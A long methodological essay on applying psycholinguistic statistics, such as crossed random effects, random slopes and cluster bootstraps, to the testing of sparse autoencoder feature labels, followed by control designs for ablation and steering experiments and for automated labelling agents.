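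Statisticians call an effect *fixed* if it would be the same in every repetition of the experiment, and *random* if it would change with a new sample. The fallacy is to treat the effects of particular words as fixed even though another researcher would have picked different words.

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020) gives a deliberately absurd example. Many laboratories each choose their own pictures of landscapes and houses, show them to volunteers, and test whether people respond faster to pictures whose file size is an even number of bytes. With enough volunteers, nearly every laboratory will find a significant effect, because the even-sized pictures in any particular set happen to be slightly easier or slightly harder than the others. Half of the laboratories will find faster responses to the even-sized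 pictures, and half will find slower ones.

### From two analyses to one model

The first remedy was to analyse the data twice. The by-subjects analysis averages over the words and compares conditions across volunteers, which gives a statistic called F₁. The by-items analysis averages over the volunteers and compares conditions across words, which gives F₂. Clark combined the two into a single statistic:

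$$\text{min-}F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

With 24 volunteers and 40 words, F₁ = 9 and F₂ = 5 are both significant, since the cutoffs are a little above 4. But min-F′ is 45/14, or about 3.2, which is not significant because its cutoff is about 4.

Researchers widely thought min-F′ was too strict, and the usual rule became that F₁ and F₂ should both be significant. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulated experiments to show that this rule still produces too many false positives. The rule fails because a difference between conditions can come from chance variation in both the words and the volunteers at once, and each test accounts for only one of them. Forster and Dickinson also confirmed that min-F′ is very conservative when the words vary little or the volunteers respond similarly to the treatment.

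Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, popularised a single model that allows for both. They explain it with invented data in which volunteers respond to a word after a short or a long delay. One response time breaks down like this:

$$475 \approx 522.2 - 19 - 26.2 + 11 - 28.3 + 15.4$$

The overall average for the long delay is 522.2 milliseconds, and the short delay speeds people up by 19. This volunteer is 26.2 faster than average but gains 11 less from the short delay. The word is 28.3 faster than average, and the last 15.4 is unexplained. The overall average and the 19-millisecond speedup are fixed effects, and the adjustments for the volunteer and the word are random effects. The random effects are *crossed* because every volunteer sees every word. The software estimates how widely such adjustments vary, rather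 than treating each one as a separate fact to establish, and uses that variation to calculate how much the 19 might change with new volunteers and new words.

### The dispute over random slopes

The volunteer in this example has two adjustments. A *random intercept* applies in both conditions, while a *random slope* changes the size of the effect under test. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the difference with a trial of two cat-food recipes. Some cats eat more at every meal, which doesn't favour either recipe. Others prefer one recipe, and in a trial of only seven cats, a few such preferences can make that recipe look better for cats in general.

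Barr and colleagues found that many psycholinguists were leaving the slopes out. Of 20 articles in one journal that used these models, six had only random intercepts and another six didn't specify the random effects. They then simulated experiments with 24 volunteers and 12 or 24 items, in which every item appeared in both conditions and the true effect was zero. At the usual 5% threshold, models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 44–50% of the experiments. Models with all the slopes the design allowed, which the team calls *maximal*, did so in about 6–7%. Ignoring the items gave fewer false positives (14–18%) than including them with intercepts only.

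Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that maximal models often have more parameters than the data can support. In one experiment with three two-way factors, 56 volunteers and 32 items, the maximal model has 72 parameters for the random effects alone. The software took 39,004 steps to converge, and the estimates were partly redundant. Removing the terms that the data didn't support left two random intercepts and one random slope. Both models led to the same conclusions about the experimental effects.

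Dropping terms is risky because a small experiment may not detect a slope that matters. Baayen and colleagues built differences between volunteers' slopes into the invented data for their example, but the test for whether the model needs the extra terms gives p = 0.23. A researcher who followed that test would remove a real source of variation.

Both sides agree that the model should include a random slope for the effect under test, at least when the data can support it. Bates and colleagues call it essential to examine an effect with its own slope in the model. Frossard and Renaud recount that one team retracted a published article on make-up preferences and hormone levels solely because its analysis had included random intercepts but no random slopes.

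Even researchers who follow Barr and colleagues' advice can end up without slopes. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) started from a maximal model, removed slopes until the software could fit it, and ended with only intercepts. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a study of people, did the same because it had only 24 items in each direction of translation. Barr and colleagues suggest first dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes. Doing so hardly affected the error rate in their simulations.

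### What changes when the subject is a language model

Interpretability researchers already use these methods on data from people. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) tested whether SAE features help predict how long people read each word, and included random intercepts for readers and items. A feature's activations don't vary from run to run, so a test of a label has no equivalent of the readers, and the test sentences are the main sample.

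The fallacy is easier to commit because the measurements have no noise. Two lists of words will almost always differ at least slightly in average activation, and rerunning them will reproduce the difference exactly but add no evidence about other words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly warns that models' written answers often vary less than people's, which can make effects look larger and more certain than they are.

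Generating more sentences from the same material has a similar problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests subject–verb agreement with 32,000 prompts, but they all come from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each word in singular and plural. Sentences that share a template or a word form a *cluster*, because any peculiarity of that template or word affects all of them. The study sensibly uses separate templates and words for choosing features and for testing them. But dividing ten templates among five such stages leaves an average of two per stage, so the results give little information about how much templates vary.

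Subtracting the activations within each pair simplifies the analysis. Let *a* be the activation for word pair *p* in sentence frame *f*, with *x* = 1 for the target word and 0 for its control. The full model is

$$a = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + (P_{0p} + P_{1p}x) + (F_{0f} + F_{1f}x) + \varepsilon$$

where *P*₀ and *F*₀ are the random intercepts for pairs and frames, and *P*₁ and *F*₁ are the random slopes. In the difference between target and control, everything that applies to both words cancels out:

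$$d_{pf} = \beta_1 + P_{1p} + F_{1f} + e_{pf}$$

The slopes have become intercepts, so the simplest mixed model of the differences already contains the terms that Barr and colleagues want. In R, the statistics program that most psycholinguists use, it is

`difference ~ 1 + (1 | pair) + (1 | frame)`

The tilde means "predicted by" (Winter, 2013, *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications*). The first 1 stands for the average difference, and the bracketed terms let it vary between pairs and between frames. If the words in a pair still differ slightly in frequency, the formula can also include that frequency difference.

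### Eight word pairs or forty

Suppose an experimenter tests the label "abstract ideas" with eight word pairs, such as *motive* and *ladder*. Each pair goes into the same 25 sentence frames, such as "Nobody said anything about the ___ until Tuesday", which gives 200 differences in activation. On average, the feature's activation is 1.0 higher on the abstract word. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 between word pairs and 1.0 between frames within a pair.

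Treating the 200 differences as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2 + 1.0^2}{200}} \approx 0.13$$

so *t*, the average divided by its standard error, is 7.8. That would be overwhelming evidence. But the experiment contains only eight word pairs, and the variation between them averages out over eight, not 200:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{8} + \frac{1.0^2}{200}} \approx 0.54$$

Now *t* is 1.9 with 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of pairs. To be significant, *t* would have to exceed 2.36, so this experiment doesn't establish that the feature responds more strongly to abstract words in general. The label may still be right, since the best estimate of the difference remains 1.0.

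With 40 pairs in five frames each, the experimenter still has 200 differences, but the evidence is much stronger:

| Design and analysis | Standard error | *t* | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs, 25 frames each, all differences treated as independent | 0.13 | 7.8 | 199 |
| 8 pairs, 25 frames each, allowing for word pairs | 0.54 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 40 pairs, 5 frames each, allowing for word pairs | 0.25 | 4.0 | 39 |

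If abstractness had no effect, the analysis in the first row would still indicate an effect more than 60% of the time. Adding frames to the eight pairs hardly helps, since the standard error would be 0.53 even with a million frames.

The size of the effect can also vary between frames. Suppose a quarter of the variance within pairs comes from differences between frames. If all 40 pairs share the same five frames, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the experimenter instead spreads the same number of sentences over 25 frames, giving each pair five of them and using every frame equally often, it rises only to 0.26.

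These numbers also help to plan the size of a test. *Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. If the true difference is 1.0, a test with eight pairs detects it only about 36% of the time, and one with 40 pairs about 98% of the time. With five frames per pair, about 22 pairs would give the conventional power of 80%. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly 80 pairs. A small pilot can estimate the standard deviation between pairs, although an estimate from eight pairs is rough.

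Pairing increases power too. In Barr and colleagues' simulated experiments with 24 items, maximal models detected a true effect 61% of the time when each item appeared in both conditions, and 36% of the time when each condition had its own items. These figures don't apply directly to features because they include variation between volunteers, but pairing also increases power when testing features.

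### A simpler analysis

Someone who doesn't want to fit a mixed model can average the differences for each word pair and run an ordinary *t*-test on the averages. With equal numbers of frames, this gives exactly the 0.54 and 1.9 in the table. It also produces an average for every pair, which is natural to publish and can be more informative than the test. An overall difference of 1.0 could come from seven pairs at 0.1 and one at 7.3, which would suggest a feature for one particular word.

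The *cluster bootstrap* needs even fewer assumptions about the data. A program draws eight word pairs at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all 25 differences for each pair it draws. It averages these differences, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing the 200 differences one by one would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent. If the frames also vary a lot, the program can redraw both the pairs and the frames each time.

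With only eight pairs as clusters, the bootstrap interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for how imprecisely eight pairs estimate the variation between pairs. In the example, the bootstrap would give a range of about 0.02 to 1.98, which just excludes zero, whereas the *t*-test gives −0.27 to 2.27. With 40 pairs, the two methods nearly agree. The bootstrap gives 0.52 to 1.48, and the *t*-test gives 0.50 to 1.50.

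Mixed models also have difficulties with small samples. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated test scores with some clustering and found that the software could estimate the variation between clusters as zero. The model then treats every observation as independent, without warning. If a mixed model estimates no variation between word pairs, the averages for each pair will show whether that is plausible.

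### When most activations are zero

All these calculations work best when the differences are spread fairly evenly around their average. But most SAE features are inactive on most text, so many of the differences may be exactly zero.

An average doesn't show whether a feature fires rarely or weakly. Suppose one feature fires on 60% of deceptive passages and 10% of honest ones, with an average strength of 5.0 when it fires. Another feature fires on every passage, at 3.0 for deceptive ones and 0.5 for honest ones. Both average 3.0 on deceptive passages and 0.5 on honest ones, but the first doesn't fire at all on 40% of the deceptive passages.

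The *two-part* or *hurdle* model, which *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (2025) describes as widely used for data with many zeros, separates the two questions:

$$\text{average activation} = P(\text{fires}) \times \text{average strength when it fires}$$

Biologists have the same problem with genes, most of which may be inactive in a given cell. *Doloris* (2025) first models whether a gene is active, then how active it is. For a feature, a logistic regression predicts the probability of firing, and an ordinary regression on the passages where the feature fired predicts how strongly it fires. Both regressions need the random effects for pairs and frames.

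The second part no longer compares matched sentences. If a feature fires on 60 deceptive sentences and ten honest ones, those ten are an unusual group, and their deceptive partners may not be among the 60. It is safer to compare activation strengths only within pairs where both sentences activate the feature, and to treat the result as secondary.

The first part can fail for a feature with a perfect label. If the feature fires on every deceptive passage and on no honest one, the logistic regression has no finite best estimate, and the software may report a huge effect with an even larger standard error. A *sign-flip test* avoids this problem. For each word pair, the experimenter subtracts the share of honest passages that activate the feature from the share of deceptive ones. If deception makes no difference, each result is as likely to be negative as positive. The test counts how many combinations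 of plus and minus signs give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Eight pairs have 256 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. With five pairs it is 6%, so even a perfect result can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

### When models, seeds and features are samples too

The claim determines what the experimenter needs to sample. To say that one feature in one SAE responds to deception, they need to sample only test items. To say that this type of SAE usually learns such a feature, they also need several SAEs trained with different random seeds. A claim about language models in general requires several models, and a claim that a labelling method produces accurate labels requires a sample of its labels.

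*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats seeds this way. It trains each version of an SAE 13 times and compares versions with a *permutation test*, which reassigns the results to the versions at random and counts how often the gap between versions is at least as large as the real one. The number of seeds limits how small the p-value can be. Three seeds per version allow only 20 assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 10%.

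Models are harder to sample well because they come in families. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models on benchmarks covering 63 languages, but six of the models come in pairs, each from a single developer. Two models that share a tokeniser and much of their training data are less informative than two unrelated ones. A label that holds in three sizes of Gemma has passed a test on only one family.

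*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses crossed random effects for the model, the language of the training examples and the language of the test. This suits a study of how the similarity between two languages affects the result. A researcher who wants to know only whether one feature works in Serbian doesn't need a random effect for language.

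### GPT-4's counting and later model evaluations

Ball and colleagues showed in 2024 how the fallacy affects claims about what a model can do. They asked GPT-4 to count how often *mango* appeared in random lists of *mango* and *peach*, with 500 lists for each version of the task. These are the shares of correct answers:

| List length | Original question | Reworded question | *Airedale* and *aspidistra* | *Mango* about 70% of the list |
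|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

The rewording only put the list before the question. The usual margin of error for the 89.0%, with 500 lists, is 2.7 percentage points. That margin accounts only for the choice of lists, and the 89.0% came from a single wording. Ball and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much to support a yes or no answer to whether language models can count.

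GPT-4 is long out of date, and the figures don't describe current models, but the statistical problem is the same for any model. The study tried only one rewording and one other pair of words, which is enough to show that these choices matter but not to estimate how much a typical rewording would change the score. Estimating that would take dozens of wordings, with wording treated as a random effect.

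Researchers have since used mixed models in model evaluation. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgements, tested 12 models and found that differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variation and differences between models for 2.6%. About 91% was within the same model and item. The study checked its mixed model using standard errors clustered by item and found the same pattern of significant effects.

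Uppadhyay and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variation in scores on tests of language understanding. On tests of reasoning, the largest share of the variation, 46.3%, came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. A ranking of models on one reasoning benchmark may therefore not hold on another. Similarly, a feature's response to one set of word pairs may not hold for a different set.

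Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairwise comparisons were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and three were significant after it. The first version of the mixed model had a random intercept for subjects but not for questions, which made the standard error of a comparison too large (0.0157 instead of 0.0130). All six models answered the same questions, so a hard question lowers all their scores and shouldn't add uncertainty to the comparison.

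Leaving out a random intercept reduces precision in this case, whereas leaving out a random slope can produce false positives. The final statistical model still has no random slope to let one language model be relatively better at law and another at physics. By Barr and colleagues' reasoning, its comparisons therefore apply to new questions in these 14 subjects, but not necessarily to new subjects.

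### When the items are not a sample

One reply to Clark is that some experiments test every possible item instead of a sample. If the label is "days of the week", the experimenter can test all seven. A feature that fires on six of them and misses Thursday has a miss rate of one in seven by day, and there are no other days to test. The sentence frames around the days are still a sample, so they need a random effect even though the days don't. Running a feature on every token in the model's vocabulary is also exhaustive, but only for single tokens without earlier context.

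For most labels, it isn't possible to test every relevant sentence. Baayen and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible sentences to list, so nearly all language materials have to be a sample.

The experimenter can also limit the claim to the tested items. "The feature's activation was 1.0 higher on these eight abstract words, in these 25 frames" needs no standard error, because running the model again would give the same number. This claim is legitimate and sometimes useful. For example, a company that wants to block 50 known scam messages only needs to know whether the feature fires on those 50. But the label "abstract" also covers words that nobody has tested, and Ball and colleagues call the narrower claim uninteresting for that reason.

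Frossard and Renaud argue that random effects don't require random selection, in answer to some researchers' objection that a sampling model can't apply to carefully chosen items. Random effects represent the fact that the researcher could have chosen other items and wants the conclusion to cover those too.

But if a language model wrote all 40 lies and they all concern broken household objects, the standard error describes only how much the result would vary with 40 more lies of the same kind. It doesn't measure how the result would change for lies about tax fraud.

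## Controls for tests that change the feature's activation

All the tests so far change the text and measure the feature. They can show whether deception in a text makes the "deception" feature fire. But the label can also be read to mean that the feature makes the model deceive. An engineer who suppresses the feature to make a model more honest relies on this second claim, which can be false even when the first is true. For example, a feature for courtroom vocabulary may be active whenever the model is about to write *guilty*, even if other features cause the model to write the word.

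### Three ways to change an activation

Testing the second claim means changing the feature while the text stays the same. Let *h* be the model's internal state at one token and *d* the feature's decoder direction. The three usual methods all add some multiple of that direction:

$$h' = h + \delta\, d$$

*Ablation* switches the feature off, so δ is the negative of its current activation. *Steering* adds an amount the experimenter chooses. *Activation transfer*, also called patching, gives the feature the value it had on another text, so δ is its activation on that text (the donor) minus its activation on the current text (the recipient). Huang and colleagues used transfers in their 2023 audit of OpenAI's neuron labels.

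Ablation has no effect where the feature is already at zero, so it should be tested on texts where the feature is active. Steering can push a feature far beyond any value it reaches on real text, whereas a transfer uses a value the model has produced. Adding the change to the original internal state is better than replacing that state with the SAE's reconstruction, because replacing it also introduces reconstruction error.

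Features whose activations vary with a model's answers often have little effect on those answers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. They ranked features by how their activations varied with the model's answers. Ablating the top feature hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 40.3% with an edit only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their wider comparison across four models supports the same conclusion. Regressions on a feature's activations typically overestimated its effect by a factor of tens to hundreds.

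Predictions from the model's gradient did much better. The gradient, ∇*F*, records how fast an output *F* changes as each number in the internal state changes, so for a small edit

$$\text{effect} \approx \delta\, d^{\top} \nabla F(h)$$

When an ablation had any effect, this formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression probably scored so low partly because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for features that are inactive there.

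Guo and colleagues also prove that natural text is generally not enough to settle the question. It shows how the output varies along the directions in which the internal state varies across the texts, but an edit can move the state in a direction outside that variation.

### Minimal pairs with different continuations

Testing the second claim requires separate minimal pairs because the test now measures the model's next word. Both texts in a pair must be acceptable, and they must call for different continuations. BLiMP's pairs don't meet this requirement because one sentence in each pair is ungrammatical.

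In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built suitable pairs from SyntaxGym, a collection of psycholinguistic test suites for language models. They kept only the grammatical versions of each item and cut them off before the critical word. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with *is*, and "The authors near the senators" with *are*. They then used templates to produce enough pairs for 400 training and 100 test examples on each of 29 tasks.

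An intervention on the first text succeeds if it makes *are* more likely relative to *is*. With *p* for the model's probabilities before the edit and *p*′ for those after it, the score is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{is})}{p(\textit{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\textit{are})}{p'(\textit{is})}\right)$$

If an edit lowers the probability of *is* from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the probability of *are* from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. An edit that changes neither probability scores 0. Random directions averaged 0.05 or less in every model.

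The most effective method trained a direction specifically to produce the desired word. Its average score was 10.7 in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, compared with 3.7 for a linear probe. Arora and colleagues then gave the methods a control task in which the correct words were arbitrary, such as *dog* and *give* in place of *he* and *she*. After they subtracted the control scores, the trained direction scored 3.3 and the probe 4.2. Much of the trained direction's advantage had come from its ability to make the model produce arbitrary words. The same danger arises when researchers choose features for their effect on a word and then present that effect as evidence of what the features mean.

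Changing a feature may also affect attributes that its label doesn't cover. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) measures this using facts about subjects such as cities, verbs and occupations. In one example, the experimenter copies the supposed "continent" features from a text about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia", but after the same edit to "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". *Cause* is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, *Iso* is the share that leave the other attributes alone, and the final score is their average.

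SAE features scored 48.6% on cities and other entities that the researchers had not used to choose the features, and the best method scored 60.1%. But an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would fail to change the target attribute but leave every other attribute intact. The separate Cause and Iso scores are therefore more informative than their average. These results come from SAEs trained on Llama 2 in 2024. In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues added the measure to *SAEBench*, their suite of SAE tests, and found that a hierarchical type of SAE did best at typical settings.

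Every supervised method had trouble separating some attributes, such as a city's country and its language. A control attribute should therefore be one that we wouldn't expect to change, given the label. Changing Paris's country to Japan could reasonably change the local language, but it shouldn't change the spelling of *Paris*.

### Changing the subject or the distractor

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar control to its 32,000 prompts for subject–verb agreement. For the recipient text "The author near the senator", where *senator* is the distractor, copying feature values from "The authors near the senator" should switch the model's preference from *is* to *are*, but copying them from "The author near the senators" should not. An edit counts as a success only if both hold.

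Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model predicts text when they ablate each one. In many models, a few enormous values make a single direction account for most of the variation in the internal state (97% in GPT-2). An SAE may split this direction among dozens of features that partly cancel each other out. Ablating one of them disrupts this cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse, whatever the text is about.

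The researchers took the 50 features with the highest damage, the top 50 after excluding features aligned with the dominant direction, and random sets of 50 active features. From each list they picked five, adding at each step the feature that did most to shift the verb on the selection sentences. These are the success rates on test sentences with different words and templates:

| Model | Top 50 by damage | Aligned features excluded | Random features | Aligned features excluded, edit doubled |
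|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0% | 78.7% |

The random features are a good control because they went through the same selection. The best five of any 50 features have an advantage over five drawn at random, but the random features still never succeeded.

Success depended heavily on the strength of the edit. At half strength, the success rate was below 1% in all four models, so a failure at one strength is weak evidence against a feature. The number of features edited mattered much less. Editing a single feature succeeded 31.8% of the time in Pythia and 64.5% in Gemma, almost as often as editing five.

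The distractor control copies each feature's value from the text with the changed distractor. If that value is the same as before, the edit is zero and the verb can't switch. Passing the control therefore shows that the features follow the subject rather than the nearest noun, but not that the verb would stay the same if an edit as large as the main test's were made in another direction.

### Making two edits equally strong

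Comparing pushes of the same size requires a measure of size. One option is the *norm*, the length of the vector that the edit adds to the internal state. Another is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the edit changes the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

Suppose the probability of *is* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the probability of *are* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and every other word's probability stays the same. The divergence is then 0.6 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.23.

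Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared norm and KL divergence as measures of an edit's strength in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. The same decoder can rebuild an internal state from slightly different sets of activations, and they asked whether edits made from each set have the same effect. One set came from the SAE's encoder and the other from a separate calculation that minimises the reconstruction error. They scaled the second edit to match the first on one measure or the other.

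Their test materials follow good psycholinguistic practice. In the main Llama experiment, they grouped sentences into lexical blocks, each with a subject noun and a distractor noun that appeared in no other block. They chose twelve features using one set of sentences and validated the group on word forms that weren't in that set. Before the final comparison, they fixed the analysis and wrote 512 new sentence pairs, again excluding the word forms they had used for Llama. Of these, 152 pairs passed checks that the tokens lined up, the model preferred the correct verbs, and both ways of rebuilding the state were accurate enough. Each sentence in a pair was the recipient once, which gave 304 tests.

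The encoder's edit switched the verb in 175 of the 304. When the two edits had equal norms, the other edit switched it in 164 of those 175 and in one more. When they had equal KL divergence, it switched the same 175. The two edits' effects on the log odds of *is* versus *are* differed by an average of 0.181 with equal norms and 0.021 with equal KL divergence. The difference between these averages was 0.160, with a 95% interval of 0.131 to 0.191 from resampling whole blocks. Typical effects in an earlier Llama test were above 3, so differences this small matter mainly when the two verbs are nearly tied.

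KL divergence has a built-in advantage here because matching on it uses the model's output on the tested text, including the probabilities of *is* and *are*. When Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the calculation, the gap rose to 0.029 and two switches were lost. In a smaller test with *himself* and *herself*, leaving out the answer words made the two edits agree less than they did without matching. The right measure seems to depend on the task, so experimenters should choose one in advance and report both.

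In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues weakened the edit to an agreement group until its KL divergence matched that of a random group of six features. They managed this on 25 of 34 texts. The agreement group shifted the log odds towards the other verb by 0.730 on average, about seven times the random group's 0.098, and had the larger effect on 24 of the 25 texts. However, the study used only one random group, and at this strength neither group switched the verb in any text.

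Neither study tests a verbal label. The researchers chose groups of features because editing them changed the verb, and did not first write a description and derive predictions from it. To test a label this way, an experimenter would choose a feature for its label, such as "plural subjects", write down the effects the label predicts, and then run the edits. The success of single features in Pythia and Gemma suggests that such a test is feasible.

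### Controls for a labelled feature

For "plural subjects", with "The author near the senator" as the recipient, the predictions could be:

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Copy the feature from "The authors near the senator" | *Are* becomes more likely than *is* |
| Copy it from "The author near the senators" | No change |
| Edit random features at equal strength | Little or no shift towards *are* |
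| Edit similar features, such as "plural nouns", at equal strength | A smaller shift than the labelled feature gives |
| Make the first edit after "The author near the senator could" | No preference for verbs that suit a plural subject |

The control in the last row applies the edit at full strength to a matched text on which the label predicts no change. After *could*, a verb has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so the edit shouldn't shift the model's preference from, say, *sleep* to *argue*. If it does, the feature may be promoting something other than agreement. The experimenter should choose such word pairs before running the edit, since any edit will shift some pair of words at least slightly.

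The test should include more than a few random features, all active on the same texts as the labelled feature. If the labelled feature were no different from 19 random ones, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. Features similar to the labelled one are a harder comparison. Both of Anthropic's "green" features would probably have had a larger effect than random features on words related to green, but only one of them affected the answer about grass.

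Ablation tests also need a check on the replacement value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* identified the 50 GPT-2 features that caused the most damage when set to zero, and most of them did not reappear in a retrained SAE. Replacing each feature's activations with other nonzero values it normally takes gave a different top 50, and 83% of those features reappeared. A conclusion that holds only when the feature is set to zero may reflect an internal state that the model never produces by itself.

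Each of these comparisons needs more than one sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. An average near zero could therefore hide large effects in opposite directions, so it is important to report the result for each item.

Finally, the edited model must still write normally. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered a feature for *hair* in Gemma 2. At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote *hair* over and over. The second text would score higher on a count of hair-related words, so they also measured *perplexity*, which is 2 to the power of a text's average surprisal and is usually high for incoherent text. Repetitive text can have low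 perplexity, though, because after ten *hairs* in a row the eleventh is easy to predict. Counting repeated words or having a person read a sample would reveal the repetition.

### When steering produces the labelled word

Even if steering a feature produces fluent text about hair, "hair" may not describe what the feature responds to. Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. The *output score* measures how much steering the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. The *hair* feature had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0, so none of its top-activating tokens were among the tokens it most promoted. A monitor that used this feature to find text about hair could miss most of that text.

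Another feature responded strongly to the word *primary*, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Strong steering made the model repeat *school*, as if it were continuing from *primary*. Failed steering is therefore no reason to reject a label's description of what activates the feature. Features rarely scored high on both measures. Those in the first half of the model's layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

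Abstract labels have a further problem, because the words associated with a concept can pass for the concept. Steering a feature for the word *lied* will probably produce stories in which someone lied, and a judge who looks for deception will find it. A steered "reasoning" feature may likewise add *wait* to an answer without improving any step of the argument. The experimenter needs a choice in which the deceptive continuation doesn't contain the suspected word:

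- Mara broke the vase. When Tom asked who did it, Mara named
- Leo broke the vase. When Tom asked who did it, Mara named

The next word can be *Leo* or *herself*. Naming Leo is a lie in the first text and the truth in the second. These invented numbers show how steering might change the log odds of *Leo* over *herself*:

| Who broke the vase | Feature that promotes deception | Feature that promotes blaming others | Feature that promotes *lied* |
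|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Leo | −1.5 | +1.8 | +0.1 |

Measuring the change from the unsteered model removes the advantage that *Leo* has in the second text, where the name has already appeared. The first text alone can't distinguish deception from blaming others, since both features raise the odds by 2.0. Half the difference between the rows is 1.75 for the deception feature, 0.1 for the blaming feature and 0 for the word feature. Even so, the deception feature has only been shown to make a character lie. Testing whether it makes the model itself lie would require pairs in which a user asks the model a question that it can answer correctly.

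## Running controlled tests on thousands of labels

Experts writing contrast sets for Gardner and colleagues produced about 1,000 items per person-week. At that rate, writing 40 items for every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features would take one person more than 12 years. Language models can now write the passages, run them through the model being tested and revise the label for between half a cent and 12 cents per feature. But a careless setup can repeat the same flaw in thousands of tests.

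### An agent that revises its own labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system called InterpAgent. One part searches for features that distinguish groups of texts. The other starts from an existing label or from top-activating examples and repeats a loop:

1. Propose one or more labels.
2. Write 24 test passages. Half should activate the feature and half are matched controls. The released prompts also ask for edge cases and adversarial cases, which are meant to expose a weak label.
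3. Run the passages through the model and record the activations.
4. Criticise the label in light of the failures, then revise it.

The system ranks the competing labels on seven measures and averages the ranks. The measures include detection and fuzzing scores, Cohen's *d* for the difference in activation, and a language model's rating of how well the label fits. In one case, the original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology, and the revised labels added that the text was informal French.

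Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each original label with four successive revisions. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These numbers don't support their conclusion that revision consistently improves labels. With one original and four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. If the revisions were nearly identical, chance would be closer to 50%, so the right baseline is somewhere in between. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for 39.1% of features, and no single revision did so for more than 18.1%. Comparing only the original and the last revision, on new passages, would show whether revision helps.

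The French feature also shows how noisy the scores are. Two of its revised labels describe informal French in discussions of technology in slightly different words, but one had a *d* of 2.53 and the other −0.72. A negative *d* means that the feature responded more strongly to the controls. All four revisions kept the topic of technology. Testing the feature on French recipes and English troubleshooting posts would show whether it depends on the language, the topic or both.

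### Training the labeller on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses activations to train the model that writes the labels. The researchers first fine-tune a language model on Neuronpedia's labels to describe a feature from its decoder direction. The model then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features, and a second model writes four short texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Further training raises the probability of the best candidate relative to a lower-scoring one, and a second round repeats the process with the improved labeller.

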